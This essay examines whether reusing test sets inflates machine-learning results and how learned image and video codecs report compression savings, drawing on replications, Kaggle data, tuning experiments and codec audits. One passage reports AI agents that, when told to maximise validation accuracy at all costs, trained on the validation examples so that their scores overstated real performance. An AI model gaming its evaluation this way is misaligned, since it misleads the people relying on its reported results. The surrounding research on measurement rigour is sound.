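Statistical theory gave reason to expect that reusing a test set would do serious damage. Mania, Miller and colleagues explain in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) that if researchers fix $k$ models before seeing any test score, the largest error among the scores on $n$ test items is on the order of $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. If they use earlier scores to build later models, a simple strategy can push the error to about $\sqrt{k/n}$. For 1,000 models and 50,000 images, the error is roughly 1 point if the scores are not used this way and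 14 points if they are. Experiments found errors far smaller than 14 points. The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes its authors as "deeply surprised" that the reuse of test sets in thousands of papers had apparently caused no such problem.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Researchers had for years compared image classifiers on the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) tested a broad range of models on new pictures. Accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points, but less for the newer models.

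A year later Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, added ImageNet and more models. They closely followed the original procedures for building the test sets. For ImageNet they took photographs from a similar period on Flickr, the original source, and paid crowd workers to check them under similar instructions. The new test sets had 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

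Scores could be lower on the new pictures because years of tuning inflated the old scores or because the new pictures are harder. Chance explains only about one point on 10,000 pictures. Recht and his colleagues separated tuning from difficulty by comparing old models with new ones. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the old test set, so if tuning had inflated the scores, their lead over older models should have shrunk on the new pictures. Their lead grew instead, with each point on the old pictures becoming about 1.7 points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 for ImageNet. AlexNet, an early neural network for images, trailed the best ImageNet model by 26.4 points on the old pictures and by 28.2 on the new.

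Recht and his colleagues also showed how easily a test set's difficulty can change. They had several crowd workers look at each candidate photograph and decide whether to select it as an example of its class. Models scored 2.1 points higher on average than on the original set when the new set used the photographs selected most often, and 11.8 points lower when it matched the original set's selection rates. All these photographs had correct labels, so a detail of the cleaning procedure moved scores by about 14 points without any tuning.

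Recht and his colleagues point out that tuning could still have inflated every model's score by a constant amount, which their method can't detect. That wouldn't matter to people who only want to rank the models. A more serious limit is that each new score was uncertain by almost a point either way, though this is small compared with the models' range of 21% to 83% accuracy on the old ImageNet pictures. On the new pictures, the model that had been best came third and the one that had been fourth came first, although both scored 72.2%. The experiment is good evidence that a decade of progress was real, but much weaker evidence about a half-point gain claimed in a single paper.

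### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, splits each test set into a public and a private part. Contestants see their public score after every submission and can tune on it as often as the rules allow. The private score decides the winner and is hidden until the end. If the split is random, the two parts are equally difficult, so a public score that is consistently higher than the private one is a sign of overfitting.

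Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, the average difference between the two scores was mostly within two percentage points and was negative about as often as positive, as expected by chance. Five competitions had larger differences. One of them had a non-random split, and the other four had very small test sets, such as a public part with 90 items or a set of about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and her colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks.

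An average over all submissions could hide overfitting among the best ones, which contestants have tuned most, so Roelofs and her colleagues looked separately at the top 10% by public score. Of the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions, two showed no visible bias in this group. In a third, the private scores were about a point higher than the public ones, and in the fourth about a point lower. They also calculated how often a random split of the same test items would produce a difference between public and private scores as large as the real one. Large differences were more common than this calculation predicts, and the excess was greatest among the top submissions and smallest among each team's first submissions. One would expect this pattern from mild overfitting, though many submissions used the same software and so tended to make the same errors.

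An inflation of one point or less is remarkably small for a contest with 35,000 submissions, but not for a paper whose whole gain is one point. Kaggle contestants also have a reason not to chase every increase in the public score, because they know the private score will decide the result. Papers are seldom scored on a private test set.

Roelofs and her colleagues chose not to study changes in rank because a large change need not mean overfitting. When hundreds of contestants have almost the same score, chance alone reshuffles them. This is sensible for their question, but the view is mostly about rankings, and the largest body of evidence for it is about scores.

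### Why similar models overfit less

Mania and his colleagues suggest that heavy reuse did so little damage partly because models make similar mistakes. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. Models with the same accuracies but independent mistakes would have agreed on 62%. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%, so almost a third of the test set had no effect on their ranking.

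Agreement can be turned into the correlation $\rho$ between two scores. For two models with accuracy $p$ that agree on a share $\eta$ of the items,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1-\eta}{2p(1-p)}.$$

The average ImageNet accuracy of 75.6% and agreement of 85% give a $\rho$ of about 0.59. The excess from picking the best model is proportional to $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so similarity between the models cuts it by a little over a third. Mania and his colleagues also ran an automatic search for network designs on CIFAR-10. Twenty randomly chosen designs from it had an average accuracy of 96.8% and agreed on 97.5% of the pictures, which again gives a $\rho$ of about 0.6. The reduction is smaller than in the bird example, which assumed a correlation of 0.9.

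Mania and his colleagues' main result is a guarantee about how many models can be tested on the same images before the risk that any score is off by more than one point exceeds 5%. For 50,000 test images, the standard calculation gives about 257,000 models. Accounting for the similarity between models raises that number about fourfold. Also assuming that all models get the easy images right and make independent mistakes on the rest raises it to 100 million. They acknowledge that real models don't quite meet this assumption. The guarantee also covers only models that researchers fix before seeing any test score, and its one-point margin is wider than many published gains.

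### An experiment with 36,000 models

Neither the rebuilt test sets nor Kaggle show what happens when researchers tune every model in a comparison on the test set. Fregonara and colleagues tested this directly on five classification tasks. MNIST-1D is a small artificial task based on handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 is the picture collection. The other three come from GLUE: RTE asks whether one sentence follows from another, MRPC whether two sentences mean the same, and CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical. For each task they took eight models and ran the following procedure 30 times per model:

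1. Draw a training set at random, with repeats, from all the labelled data. About 37% of the items are never drawn. Half of these become the validation set and half the test set.
2. Draw 30 combinations of hyperparameters at random, including the learning rate and the random seed.
3. Train a model with each combination and record its accuracy on both sets.
4. Pick one combination by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy, and compare the two on the test set.

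This made 7,200 trained models per task and 36,000 in all. The gap between the two choices is

$$\Delta = A(\lambda_{\text{test}}, D_{\text{test}}) - A(\lambda_{\text{val}}, D_{\text{test}}),$$

where $A(\lambda, D)$ is the accuracy on dataset $D$ of the model trained with combination $\lambda$, and $\lambda_{\text{test}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{val}}$ are the combinations that the test set and the validation set favour. The gap is never negative, because $\lambda_{\text{test}}$ has the highest test accuracy of the 30. It is zero when both sets favour the same combination, which happened in nearly half of the runs on CIFAR-10 but only about an eighth of those on MRPC.

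The validation and test sets are the same size and come from the same data, so neither is better at identifying good settings. On average, settings picked on either set should do equally well on new data, so the average gap in test accuracy between them is entirely inflation. Fregonara and colleagues checked this on the 2,000 CIFAR-10 images that Recht's group had collected. Settings picked by validation accuracy averaged 86.16% accuracy on these images, and those picked by test accuracy averaged 86.12%.

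For each task, the table gives the range across the eight models in percentage points. The run-to-run variation is the standard deviation of a validation-tuned model's test accuracy over the 30 runs. The second-to-last column counts the models that overtook at least one rival when Fregonara and colleagues tuned only that model on the test set. The last column gives the same count when they tuned all eight on it.

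| Task | Test items per run | Average gap | Run-to-run variation | Overtake when tuned alone | Overtake when all are tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.72–1.56 | 1.76–2.54 | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.21–0.29 | 1 | 0 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.26–2.81 | 1.75–2.73 | 5 | 0 |
| MRPC | 750 | 0.99–1.58 | 1.21–1.41 | 5 | 1 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.20–0.85 | 0.76–0.97 | 4 | 1 |

The gap was smaller than the run-to-run variation for 35 of the 40 pairs of model and task. Four of the five exceptions were on MRPC. The fifth, the small language model DistilBERT on RTE, had the largest gap, 2.81 points.

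Fregonara and colleagues take this as a sign that the inflation is mild, but the gap always raises the score, and averaging over several runs does not remove it. Run-to-run variation lowers a score as often as it raises it, and shrinks with averaging. If two methods are equally good and each gets one independent run, a gap of half a standard deviation raises the test-tuned method's chance of scoring higher from 50% to about 64%.

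Most of the variation in the table also comes from the choice of test items. The standard error is about 2.0 points for a score near 70% on 509 items and about 0.23 points for a score near 94% on 11,040 items, close to the spreads for RTE and CIFAR-10. Every run in this experiment drew a new test set. On a public benchmark all papers use the same test set, so much of this variation cancels when their scores are compared, but the gap cancels only if every paper's score contains it.

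### When only one method is tuned on the test set

When Fregonara and colleagues tuned all eight models on the test set, two of the 40 model-task results moved up one place in the rankings. In both cases the two models that swapped places had been almost level, 0.30 points apart on MRPC and 0.14 on CoLA. The best model stayed the same on every task. When they tuned only one model on the test set and the others on validation data, 18 of the 40 results moved up.

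With validation tuning, DistilBERT scored 81.33% on MRPC and came last. Tuning it on the test set raised its score to 82.71%, enough to pass two rivals whose validation-tuned scores were 82.30% and 82.54%. When those rivals were also tuned on the test set, they rose to 83.77% and 84.12%, and DistilBERT was last again. On three of the five tasks (MNIST-1D, RTE and MRPC), the runner-up would have beaten the best model if it alone had been tuned on the test set, so a paper that tuned only its own method this way could have announced a new record.

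The view therefore depends on $o_M$ and $o_B$ being about equal, which requires every method to have the same access to the test set and roughly the same number of tries. The experiment ensured both by giving each model 30 combinations. Published comparisons often don't meet both conditions, because baselines tend to get fewer tries and copied scores may come from papers that used a validation set. Fregonara and colleagues call such mixed comparisons unfair, and mention a 2026 audit of leaderboards for predicting drug properties in which one model deliberately tuned on the test set reached the top ranks.

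The same imbalance can hurt a newcomer that tunes properly. If the published scores on a benchmark come from test-set tuning, the newcomer's method looks worse than it is and may be harder to publish. Fregonara and colleagues suggest that the newcomer could also tune on the test set and say so. This would make the comparison fairer, but only if the newcomer knows that its rivals did the same and how many settings they tried.

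Even with equal tuning, the order survived partly because the models were far apart. On RTE, test-set tuning raised DistilBERT's score by 2.81 points and that of the leader, RoBERTa, by 1.26, but DistilBERT was almost six points behind the model ranked just above it, so its rank did not change. The stable rankings also come from averages over 30 runs. Within a single run, tuning all models on the test set reversed between 1.0 and 3.6 of the 28 model pairs on average, depending on the task. That is fewer than the 2.5 to 7.2 pairs that changed order between two validation-tuned runs, but a paper that reports one run on one test set shows readers only one of these varying results.

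### Longer searches and larger benchmarks

Fregonara and colleagues drew settings at random, so no result influenced the next choice. Researchers who adjust a method by hand and programs that search adaptively use earlier scores, which could widen the gap between test-tuned and validation-tuned results. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge this, but they used random search because the published cases of test-set tuning they knew of did. They also tried 100 combinations instead of 30 for one MNIST-1D model, with 10,000 test items. The gap stayed small compared with run-to-run variation, though the test-tuned choice still beat the validation-tuned one in 73% of runs, counting ties as half.

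The tasks were also small, and the experiment left out regression (predicting a number instead of a class) and the larger GLUE tasks. Larger test sets should make the gap smaller, as CIFAR-10 suggests. However, the leading methods on a large benchmark may also score closer together, so a small gap may still change their ranking. Nobody has yet run the same experiment on such a benchmark with closely matched methods.

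*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested longer, adaptive searches. AI agents developed models for eight datasets, with up to several hundred rounds of feedback from a validation set. Scores on that set stayed close to scores on data the agents never saw. Bertran and colleagues think this is because good strategies are short, which leaves little room for quirks of the validation set. When they compressed an agent's strategy into 32 tokens (word fragments), a fresh agent given only this description and the training data matched the original at 38 of 41 stages.

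The result changed when they gave the agents the validation examples themselves, told them to maximise validation accuracy at all costs and, for several tasks, made memorising more rewarding. At 38 of 102 stages, the validation score was then more than 10% better than the score on unseen data, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. Few researchers would do this deliberately, but the experiment shows that the reassuring results depend on how people use the test data.

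An adaptive search can also make real progress overall even when many of its steps bring no improvement. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) tested agents that keep the best of several changes at each round and reuse the same 2,000 evaluation items. The final systems were much better than the starting ones, but nearly 20% of the accepted changes brought no improvement on new data. A published paper resembles one step in such a search, so a field can advance even if a good share of its claimed gains are not real.

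Benchmarks that report many scores may be easier to overfit than those that report one. One explanation for the little harm seen so far is that researchers mostly react to clear improvements on the best previous score, which reveals little about the test set. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this protection weakens when a benchmark ranks models on several criteria, because there are more ways to be best. They attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks with thousands of random programs that each sent questions to one of two models, and used the feedback to combine the programs by majority vote. In one version, the attacker learned only when a program set a new record for the overall score, while in the other it saw the task-by-task scores of every program that no earlier one had beaten on every task.

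In 95% of attempts with the task-by-task scores, the combined program ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. With only the overall record, this happened in 49% of attempts. Allouah and Duchi designed the attack to overfit, and they leave open how often ordinary development has the same problem.

### Test sets that differ from the training data on purpose

All the reassuring evidence on test-set tuning comes from test data that resemble the training and validation data. Out-of-distribution benchmarks avoid this resemblance on purpose, to find out whether a model has learned the task or only the patterns of one dataset. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) examines one such benchmark, VQA-CP, which consists of questions about images. Its makers rearranged an existing dataset so that answers common in training are rare in testing.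 For example, if most training questions of a certain form have the answer "yes", most test questions of that form have the answer "no".

VQA-CP had no official validation set, and most of the methods that Teney and colleagues reviewed used the test set to choose their settings. With ordinary data, nearly the same settings work best on the validation and test sets, so choosing by test score gives only a chance advantage. In VQA-CP, the best settings for the test data can be quite different from the best for the training data. A researcher who chooses by test score therefore learns how the test set differs, which the benchmark was supposed to keep unknown. This advantage does not come from chance, so collecting more test items would not remove it.

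Teney and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a program that does not use the image. For each question, it picks a random answer, favouring answers that were rare in training for questions with the same first few words. It scored 83% on yes/no questions, against 73% for the best published method in their comparison, and 49% on questions with a number as the answer, against 31%. It was almost always wrong on the remaining questions, which have too many possible answers to guess.

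Teney and colleagues then trained a real model with a penalty that discourages it from guessing the answer from the question alone. A tuning constant sets the penalty's strength. The table compares the model without the penalty to the model at two strengths. They picked both strengths by test accuracy, the weaker one for the remaining questions and the stronger one for all questions together.

| Penalty strength | Test set, all questions | Test set, remaining questions | Held-out data like the training set, all questions |
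|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 44.0% | 64.7% |
| 5 | 51.2% | 46.0% | 59.3% |
| 12 | 55.4% | 44.2% | 54.2% |

A strength of 12 gives the highest overall test score, beating the 52.0% of the best published method in the comparison. But it lowers accuracy by more than ten points on data like the training set and barely changes accuracy on the questions that are hard to guess. A strength of 5 raises the overall test score by 12 points but accuracy on the remaining questions by only two.

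This inflation also doesn't cancel between methods. Tuning on this test set greatly helps methods with a constant that can reverse their habitual answers but does little for others, so $o_M$ and $o_B$ differ even when both groups tune equally hard. Most authors did check accuracy on ordinary data, but only after retraining their method on the original, more balanced dataset, where the loss in accuracy hardly shows. After such retraining, the model with a penalty of 12 scored 57.2%, less than three points below the version without a penalty.

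## The view that reported gains are measured differently: image and video compression

Critics of weak baselines and defenders of shared test sets disagree about how researchers tune their methods, but many engineers who work on codecs (programs that compress images, video or sound and decode them again) worry more about how researchers measure gains. They think that most published savings are correct as stated, and that anyone with the same files could reproduce them. But if one paper reports a saving of 22% and another 21%, the two have probably used different reference encoders, ranges of quality or rules for counting bits, so a reader can't tell from the percentages which codec is better.

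### Bits per pixel, PSNR and BD-rate

Researchers state the size of a compressed picture in bits per pixel. An uncompressed colour photograph takes 24 bits per pixel, eight each for red, green and blue. If a codec compresses a photograph of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels to 90,000 bytes, it uses 720,000 bits for 1.44 million pixels, or 0.5 bits per pixel.

The usual measure of quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). It starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between the original pixel values and the decoded ones:

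$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}.$$

The highest value of an 8-bit pixel is 255, and the result is in decibels (dB). Halving the MSE raises the PSNR by about 3 dB. PSNR imperfectly matches what people see, so many papers also report MS-SSIM, which compares the local structure of the two pictures at several scales.

Every lossy codec has a setting that trades size for quality. In the video standards it is the quantization parameter (QP), and a higher QP gives a smaller file and a worse picture. Encoding the same pictures at several settings gives a size and a quality for each, and the line through these points is the codec's rate-distortion curve.

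Gisle Bjøntegaard proposed the BD-rate at a standardisation meeting in 2001 as a way to reduce two such curves to one number. Let $L_A(q)$ be the logarithm (base 10) of the bits per pixel that codec A needs to reach a PSNR of $q$, and $L_B(q)$ the same for codec B. Over a range of quality from $q_0$ to $q_1$, the BD-rate of B against A is

$$\text{BD}(A \to B) = 10^{\,\frac{1}{q_1-q_0}\int_{q_0}^{q_1}\left(L_B(q)-L_A(q)\right)dq} - 1.$$

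If B needs 10% fewer bits at every quality, the difference of the logarithms is $\log_{10} 0.9$ throughout and the BD-rate is −10%. If B needs half as many bits in the lower half of the quality range and twice as many in the upper half, the differences cancel and the BD-rate is zero. The logarithm keeps the high-quality end, where files are largest, from dominating the average.

BD-rate averages the bitrate difference between two encoders over a range of quality levels, so it can hide large variation within that range. *The Bjøntegaard Bible* (Herglotz, Och and colleagues, 2023) shows this with real encoders. On one test video, a filter in the newest video standard had a BD-rate saving of 14%, but the saving ranged from 5% at low quality to about 20% at high quality. On another video, a coding tool had a BD-rate of −0.08%, although it saved bits on one side of 39 dB and used more bits on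 the other.

Most of each curve is also interpolated. Researchers often measure only four points, and software draws a smooth line through them. *Beyond Bjøntegaard* (2022) proposed checking that line against all the intermediate points an encoder can produce. Herglotz and colleagues did this for many uses of the BD-rate and found average errors below 0.5 percentage points in the standard use. Errors were higher, up to 5 points, in other uses, including comparisons between different codecs, which papers on new codecs usually make. Measuring more points could halve these errors. Four of the nine public BD-rate programs they listed use only an older interpolation method that can overshoot between points.

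### Why standards bodies fix the test conditions

Ladune and Philippe (2021) point out in *Coding standards as anchors for the CVPR CLIC video track* that a video standard specifies the compressed format and the decoder but leaves the encoder open. One encoder may search longer than another for the best way to store each part of a picture, and both produce valid files. Compression performance is therefore a property of a particular encoder with particular settings, not of a standard such as HEVC (also called H.265, from 2013) or its 2020 successor VVC (H.266).

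Ladune and Philippe prepared reference videos for a 2021 competition in which entrants had to compress short clips to about 1 megabit per second. They used HM and VTM, the official reference encoders for HEVC and VVC, and x265, a fast HEVC encoder. HM needed roughly 40% fewer bits than x265 in its default configuration, and VTM roughly 40% fewer than HM. Switching encoders within one standard therefore saved about the same percentage of bits as moving to the next standard.

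Standards bodies deal with this by fixing everything except the proposal under test. The Joint Video Experts Team (JVET), which developed VVC, does this through documents called common test conditions. Fraunhofer HHI's *Versatile Video Coding (VVC)* page lists separate ones for ordinary video, high-dynamic-range video, 360-degree video and lossless coding. A JVET document list also includes one for video coding with neural networks and one on how to calculate BD-rates. MPEG, one of the team's two parent bodies, says such a document defines test conditions, conversion practices and software configurations, and recommends it for technical contributions to later meetings.

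For ordinary video, the common test conditions prescribe the test videos and four quantization parameters (22, 27, 32 and 37). Researchers proposing a new coding tool encode these videos with and without the tool, in the same software, and report the BD-rate between the two runs. Herglotz and colleagues note that such gains are often close to 1%. The effect of any other difference between the runs could easily be larger.

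These rules apply to people who want to change a standard. Researchers who publish on learned codecs, which use neural networks in place of many hand-designed steps, can choose their own anchor and settings.

### Published savings of learned image codecs

A new learned image codec typically saves a few percent more bits than the previous best one when both are measured against VTM. In *LIC-Audit*, Fu, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined whether readers can compare these savings across papers. They searched 77 code repositories, found usable numbers in 36, and collected 353 rate-distortion curves. The main test sets are Kodak (24 photographs), Tecnick (100 pictures of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels) and CLIC Pro (41 professional photographs).

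Fu and colleagues' first results support the engineers' belief that the published numbers are sound. They could recalculate 14 published BD-rates because the anchor's curve was also available. Thirteen of the results were within 0.21 percentage points of the published value, and the other was within 0.86.

However, the anchors differ between papers. The claims that specify a version of VTM name seven different ones, and another 23 name VVC without a version. Fu and colleagues compared VTM runs that different groups had released for the same pictures, and the largest disagreement was 1.06 points on Tecnick, 1.50 on Kodak and 3.56 on CLIC Pro. The two Kodak runs that differ by 1.50 points are both labelled VTM-9.1 and document the same colour format and bit depth, so the version number does not fully identify the anchor. One of these runs, from a software library called CompressAI, appears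 unchanged in four repositories. Using it as the anchor also reproduces three of four published Kodak savings from papers that name VTM-12.1, so some authors may have copied an old curve instead of running the version they named.

A disagreement of 1.5 points is large for this field because it exceeds 12 of the 13 gaps between neighbouring codecs in the Kodak ranking. On CLIC Pro, the 3.56-point disagreement exceeds every gap.

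The measured difference between two codecs also depends on the quality range it is averaged over. Papers usually average over whatever range the two codecs' curves share, so the range varies from pair to pair. In a direct comparison on Kodak, QARV needs 3.6% more bits than WACNN. When each is compared with the same VTM run, QARV appears to need 2.1% fewer bits than WACNN, because the two averages cover different ranges.

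Fu and colleagues therefore fixed one range for each test set, such as 30.5 to 36.6 dB on Kodak, and scored only codecs whose curves span it. On a shared range, BD-rates can be chained:

$$1+\text{BD}(A\to C) = \left(1+\text{BD}(A\to B)\right)\left(1+\text{BD}(B\to C)\right).$$

With the ranges fixed, replacing one VTM run with another multiplies $1+\text{BD}$ by the same factor for every codec, so their order does not change. But the fixed ranges leave out the lowest bit rates, where the order can differ.

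Fu and colleagues then ranked the codecs by their published savings and by this common computation. The two rankings ordered 4 of 91 pairs differently on Kodak, 5 of 66 on Tecnick and 10 of 55 on CLIC Pro. On CLIC Pro, DCAE had the best published saving, but HPCM needs 3.1% fewer bits than DCAE on the common range. Published savings thus put most pairs in the right order, but a paper's claim to a new record depends on the order of the close pairs at the top.

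Papers also average PSNR over pictures in different ways. Suppose a codec decodes one picture with an MSE of 10 and another with an MSE of 90. Their PSNRs are 38.1 and 28.6 dB, which average to 33.4 dB, but averaging the errors first gives an MSE of 50 and a PSNR of 31.1 dB. Either method is fine if everyone uses it. In tests on codecs with released per-picture results, switching both curves in a comparison to another method changed the BD-rate by a median of 0.53 points, while switching only one changed it by a median of 8.5 points. The averaging method was not stated for 231 of the 306 PSNR curves.

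### Padding, rounding and bit counting

Recomputing BD-rates can't correct for differences in how the curves were made. Fu and colleagues therefore ran the public versions of eight learned codecs, six from 2025 and 2026 and two from 2023. Each of their 28,193 records covers one picture that they encoded, wrote to a file and decoded. They measured size and quality under several rules and looked for the combination that reproduced each codec's released curve. No release had stated all its rules, but for six codecs one combination clearly fitted best.

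Some authors measure the size of the compressed file, and others estimate it. A learned codec contains a network that predicts the probability of each stored value, and authors can calculate the expected file size from these probabilities without writing the file. Real files are usually a little larger than this estimate.

Papers also differ on whether they round pixel values before computing PSNR. A decoder network produces fractional values such as 127.4, while an ordinary picture file stores whole numbers. Rounding adds about 1/12 to the MSE. At 38 dB, where the MSE is about 10, that lowers the PSNR by about 0.035 dB. This small difference was enough to make a codec scored before rounding appear to need 0.3% to 0.55% fewer bits for the same quality.

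Padding is necessary because the networks accept only pictures whose width and height are multiples of some number, such as 64 or 256. The software adds a border before encoding and cuts it off after decoding, so the border uses bits without improving the picture. Tecnick's pictures are 1,200 pixels wide and high. HPCM pads them to 1,280, the next multiple of 256, which adds 14% to the area encoded. CMIC pads them to 1,216, the next multiple of 64, which adds 2.7%. Kodak's photographs are 768 by 512 pixels and need no border.

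| Codec | Year | Bits | Pixels for PSNR | Border added | Size is a multiple of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPCM | 2025 | Written | Rounded | Zeros on all sides | 256 |
| LALIC | 2025 | Written | Unrounded | Zeros on all sides | 128 |
| DCAE | 2025 | Estimated | Unrounded | Zeros on all sides | 128 |
| SAAF | 2026 | Estimated | Unrounded | Zeros on all sides | 128 |
| GLIC | 2026 | Estimated | Unrounded | Edge pixels repeated at right and bottom | 128 |
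| CMIC | 2026 | Estimated (written on Kodak) | Unrounded | Edge pixels repeated at right and bottom | 64 |

Comparing HPCM and CMIC on Tecnick shows how much these rules matter. HPCM's paper reported a saving of 22.20% against VTM-22.0, and CMIC's paper reported 21.34% against VTM-21.0, so HPCM seems to be ahead. The next table continues the comparison, with negative numbers meaning that CMIC needs fewer bits than HPCM.

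| How the two codecs are compared on Tecnick | CMIC's bits relative to HPCM's |
|---|---|
| Published savings, as if the two anchors were the same | +1.1% |
| Released curves, common range of quality | −2.33% |
| Both rerun with written bits and rounded pixels, each with its own border | −1.28% |
| The same, both with HPCM's border | +0.95% |
| The same, both with repeated edge pixels up to a multiple of 256 | +1.24% |

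CMIC takes the lead in the second row because the anchors no longer matter. CMIC seems to have used a more demanding VTM run, since three published savings against VTM-21.0 were on average 1.47 points smaller than under the common reference. In the third row, CMIC loses about a point because it no longer benefits from estimated bits and unrounded pixels, whereas HPCM had already used the stricter rules. In the fourth row, CMIC has to encode the larger border that HPCM uses, which adds about 2.3% to its bits and puts HPCM ahead again. Chance in the selection of pictures doesn't explain the reversal, because the 95% confidence intervals for the last three rows all exclude zero.

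Fu and colleagues recommend that each codec keep its own border, because anyone who uses the codec has to encode that border too. By that rule, CMIC leads HPCM on Tecnick by 1.28%. Some of that lead depends on the pictures being 1,200 pixels wide, since neither codec would need a border at 1,280. On Kodak, where neither needs one, CMIC takes 2.68% more bits than HPCM.

GLIC's published curve on Tecnick was 1.00% better than HPCM's, but when both are measured under the same rules, GLIC needs 1.43% more bits. Fu and colleagues found that estimating the number of bits instead of writing them out had made GLIC look 1.68% better, and not rounding the pixels had added another 0.52%. The remaining 0.2% came from small differences between the released curve and their rerun.

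All five of HPCM's recent rivals had used at least one measurement rule more favourable than HPCM's. Each trailed HPCM by 0.31 to 2.43 points more in the rerun than on its released curve. This pattern could arise because authors prefer flattering rules or because they prefer convenient ones, since estimating bits is quicker than writing and reading files. The public version of MLIC++, an older codec from 2023, instead needs 1.2% to 1.8% fewer bits than its published curve. LALIC was 0.7% to 2.3% ahead of MLIC++ on released curves but is level with it in the rerun.

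The quality measure also affects the gaps. HPCM's typical lead over four of its recent rivals shrank from 2.54 points by PSNR to 1.05 by MS-SSIM. The developers had trained all these models to minimise MSE, which determines PSNR, so training them for MS-SSIM might change how they rank on it.

### Why averages over Kodak can't support small gains

Two codecs rarely differ by the same amount on every picture. One may be better on foliage and the other on faces, so the BD-rate between them depends on which photographs happen to be in the test set. Fu and colleagues describe this dependence with a number $\sigma$, in percentage points, which is larger when the choice of pictures matters more. With $n$ pictures, the smallest difference that is significant at the 5% level is

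$$\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Most papers release only curves averaged over the whole test set, so a reader has to assume a value for $\sigma$. Fu and colleagues measured it in 45 comparisons between the six recent codecs and found values from 1.0 to 6.0. They suggest assuming 5.37, which is higher than 90% of these values. The limit is then $1.96 \times 5.37 / \sqrt{24}$, or 2.15%, for Kodak's 24 photographs, 1.64% for CLIC Pro and 1.05% for Tecnick. A paper that claims a 1.5% gain on Kodak and shows only average curves has not shown that the gain would hold for another 24 photographs.

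Fu and colleagues tested whether 5.37 is too cautious a value for $\sigma$, given that the typical value was only 3.3. They rescaled the bits of one codec in each pair until the two were exactly equal on average, then drew many random sets of 24 pictures. With an assumed $\sigma$ of 3, the rule wrongly indicated a difference on 12.0% of the sets, more than twice the intended 5%. With 5.37, it did so on 1.6%.

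The limit applies only to average curves. If authors release results for each picture, anyone can compare two codecs on the same photographs and measure $\sigma$ directly. Of the 45 comparisons, 18 were below the limit, but 12 of these were significant when tested on the per-picture results. For example, DCAE needs only 0.53% more bits than SAAF on Kodak, with a 95% interval of 0.16% to 0.97%. That interval treats the pair as the only comparison, and the difference is no longer significant if all 15 pairs on Kodak are tested together.

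Fu and colleagues calculate that when authors release only averages, a test set would need about 227 pictures to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain. That figure accounts only for variation from the choice of pictures. The researchers did not retrain any network, so nobody knows how much these small gaps would change with a different random seed.

Averaging can cause worse problems with video, because some videos need far more bits than others. Suppose that, at the same quality, codec A needs 10 megabits per second for a football match and 1 for a news reader, and codec B needs 9.5 and 1.3. If the bitrates are averaged before the codecs are compared, B saves 1.8%. If the codecs are compared on each video first, B needs 5% less for the match but 30% more for the news reader, or 12.5% more on average. Yilmaz, Keleş and Tekalp (2024), in *The Practice of Averaging Rate-Distortion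 Curves over Testsets to Compare Learned Video*, found such a contradiction when comparing two recent learned codecs on UVG, a common set of test videos. They recommend calculating a BD-rate for each video and then averaging, as standards bodies do.

### HEVC as an anchor for video codecs

In compressed video, some frames are complete pictures, called intra frames. The codec stores the frames between them as changes from other frames, which takes far fewer bits. The distance from one intra frame to the next is the intra period. A broadcaster needs regular intra frames so that viewers can switch channels, but a video call can manage with one at the start.

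Most papers on learned video codecs have reported savings against HEVC. The next table, from Pärnamaa, Lumiste and colleagues' *MLVC* (2026), shows how much that baseline can vary with the encoder and its settings. They ran HEVC encoders with the settings used in earlier papers, and some others, on the same test videos, HEVC Class B. The table compares each result with that of the HEVC encoder built into an Intel processor. A positive number means that the encoder needs more bits than Intel's for the same PSNR.

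| HEVC encoder and preset | Intra period | Bits relative to the Intel encoder | Learned codec that used it as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| x265, very fast | 10 frames | +39.6% | DVC |
| x265, medium | 12 frames | +21.3% | A codebook-based codec |
| x265, very slow | 10 frames | +16.3% | DCVC |
| x265, fast | One intra frame only | +7.1% | MobileCodec, MobileNVC |
| Intel hardware, fast | One intra frame only | 0 | MLVC |
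| x265, very slow | One intra frame only | −3.3% | |
| Intel hardware, very slow | One intra frame only | −7.5% | |
| x265, very slow, psycho-visual options off | One intra frame only | −17.4% | |
| HM, low delay, one-directional | One intra frame only | −34.4% | |
| HM, low delay, 10-bit | One intra frame only | −41.7% | DCVC-RT |

All these encoders follow the same standard, but the weakest needs 2.4 times as many bits as the strongest. With the very slow preset, x265 needs about 20% more bits with an intra frame every ten frames than with a single one at the start. Turning off the psycho-visual options reduces the bits needed by about another 15%. These options, which are on by default, lower the PSNR because they spend bits where viewers will notice them. An anchor with default settings therefore looks worse on a PSNR chart than the same encoder tuned for PSNR.

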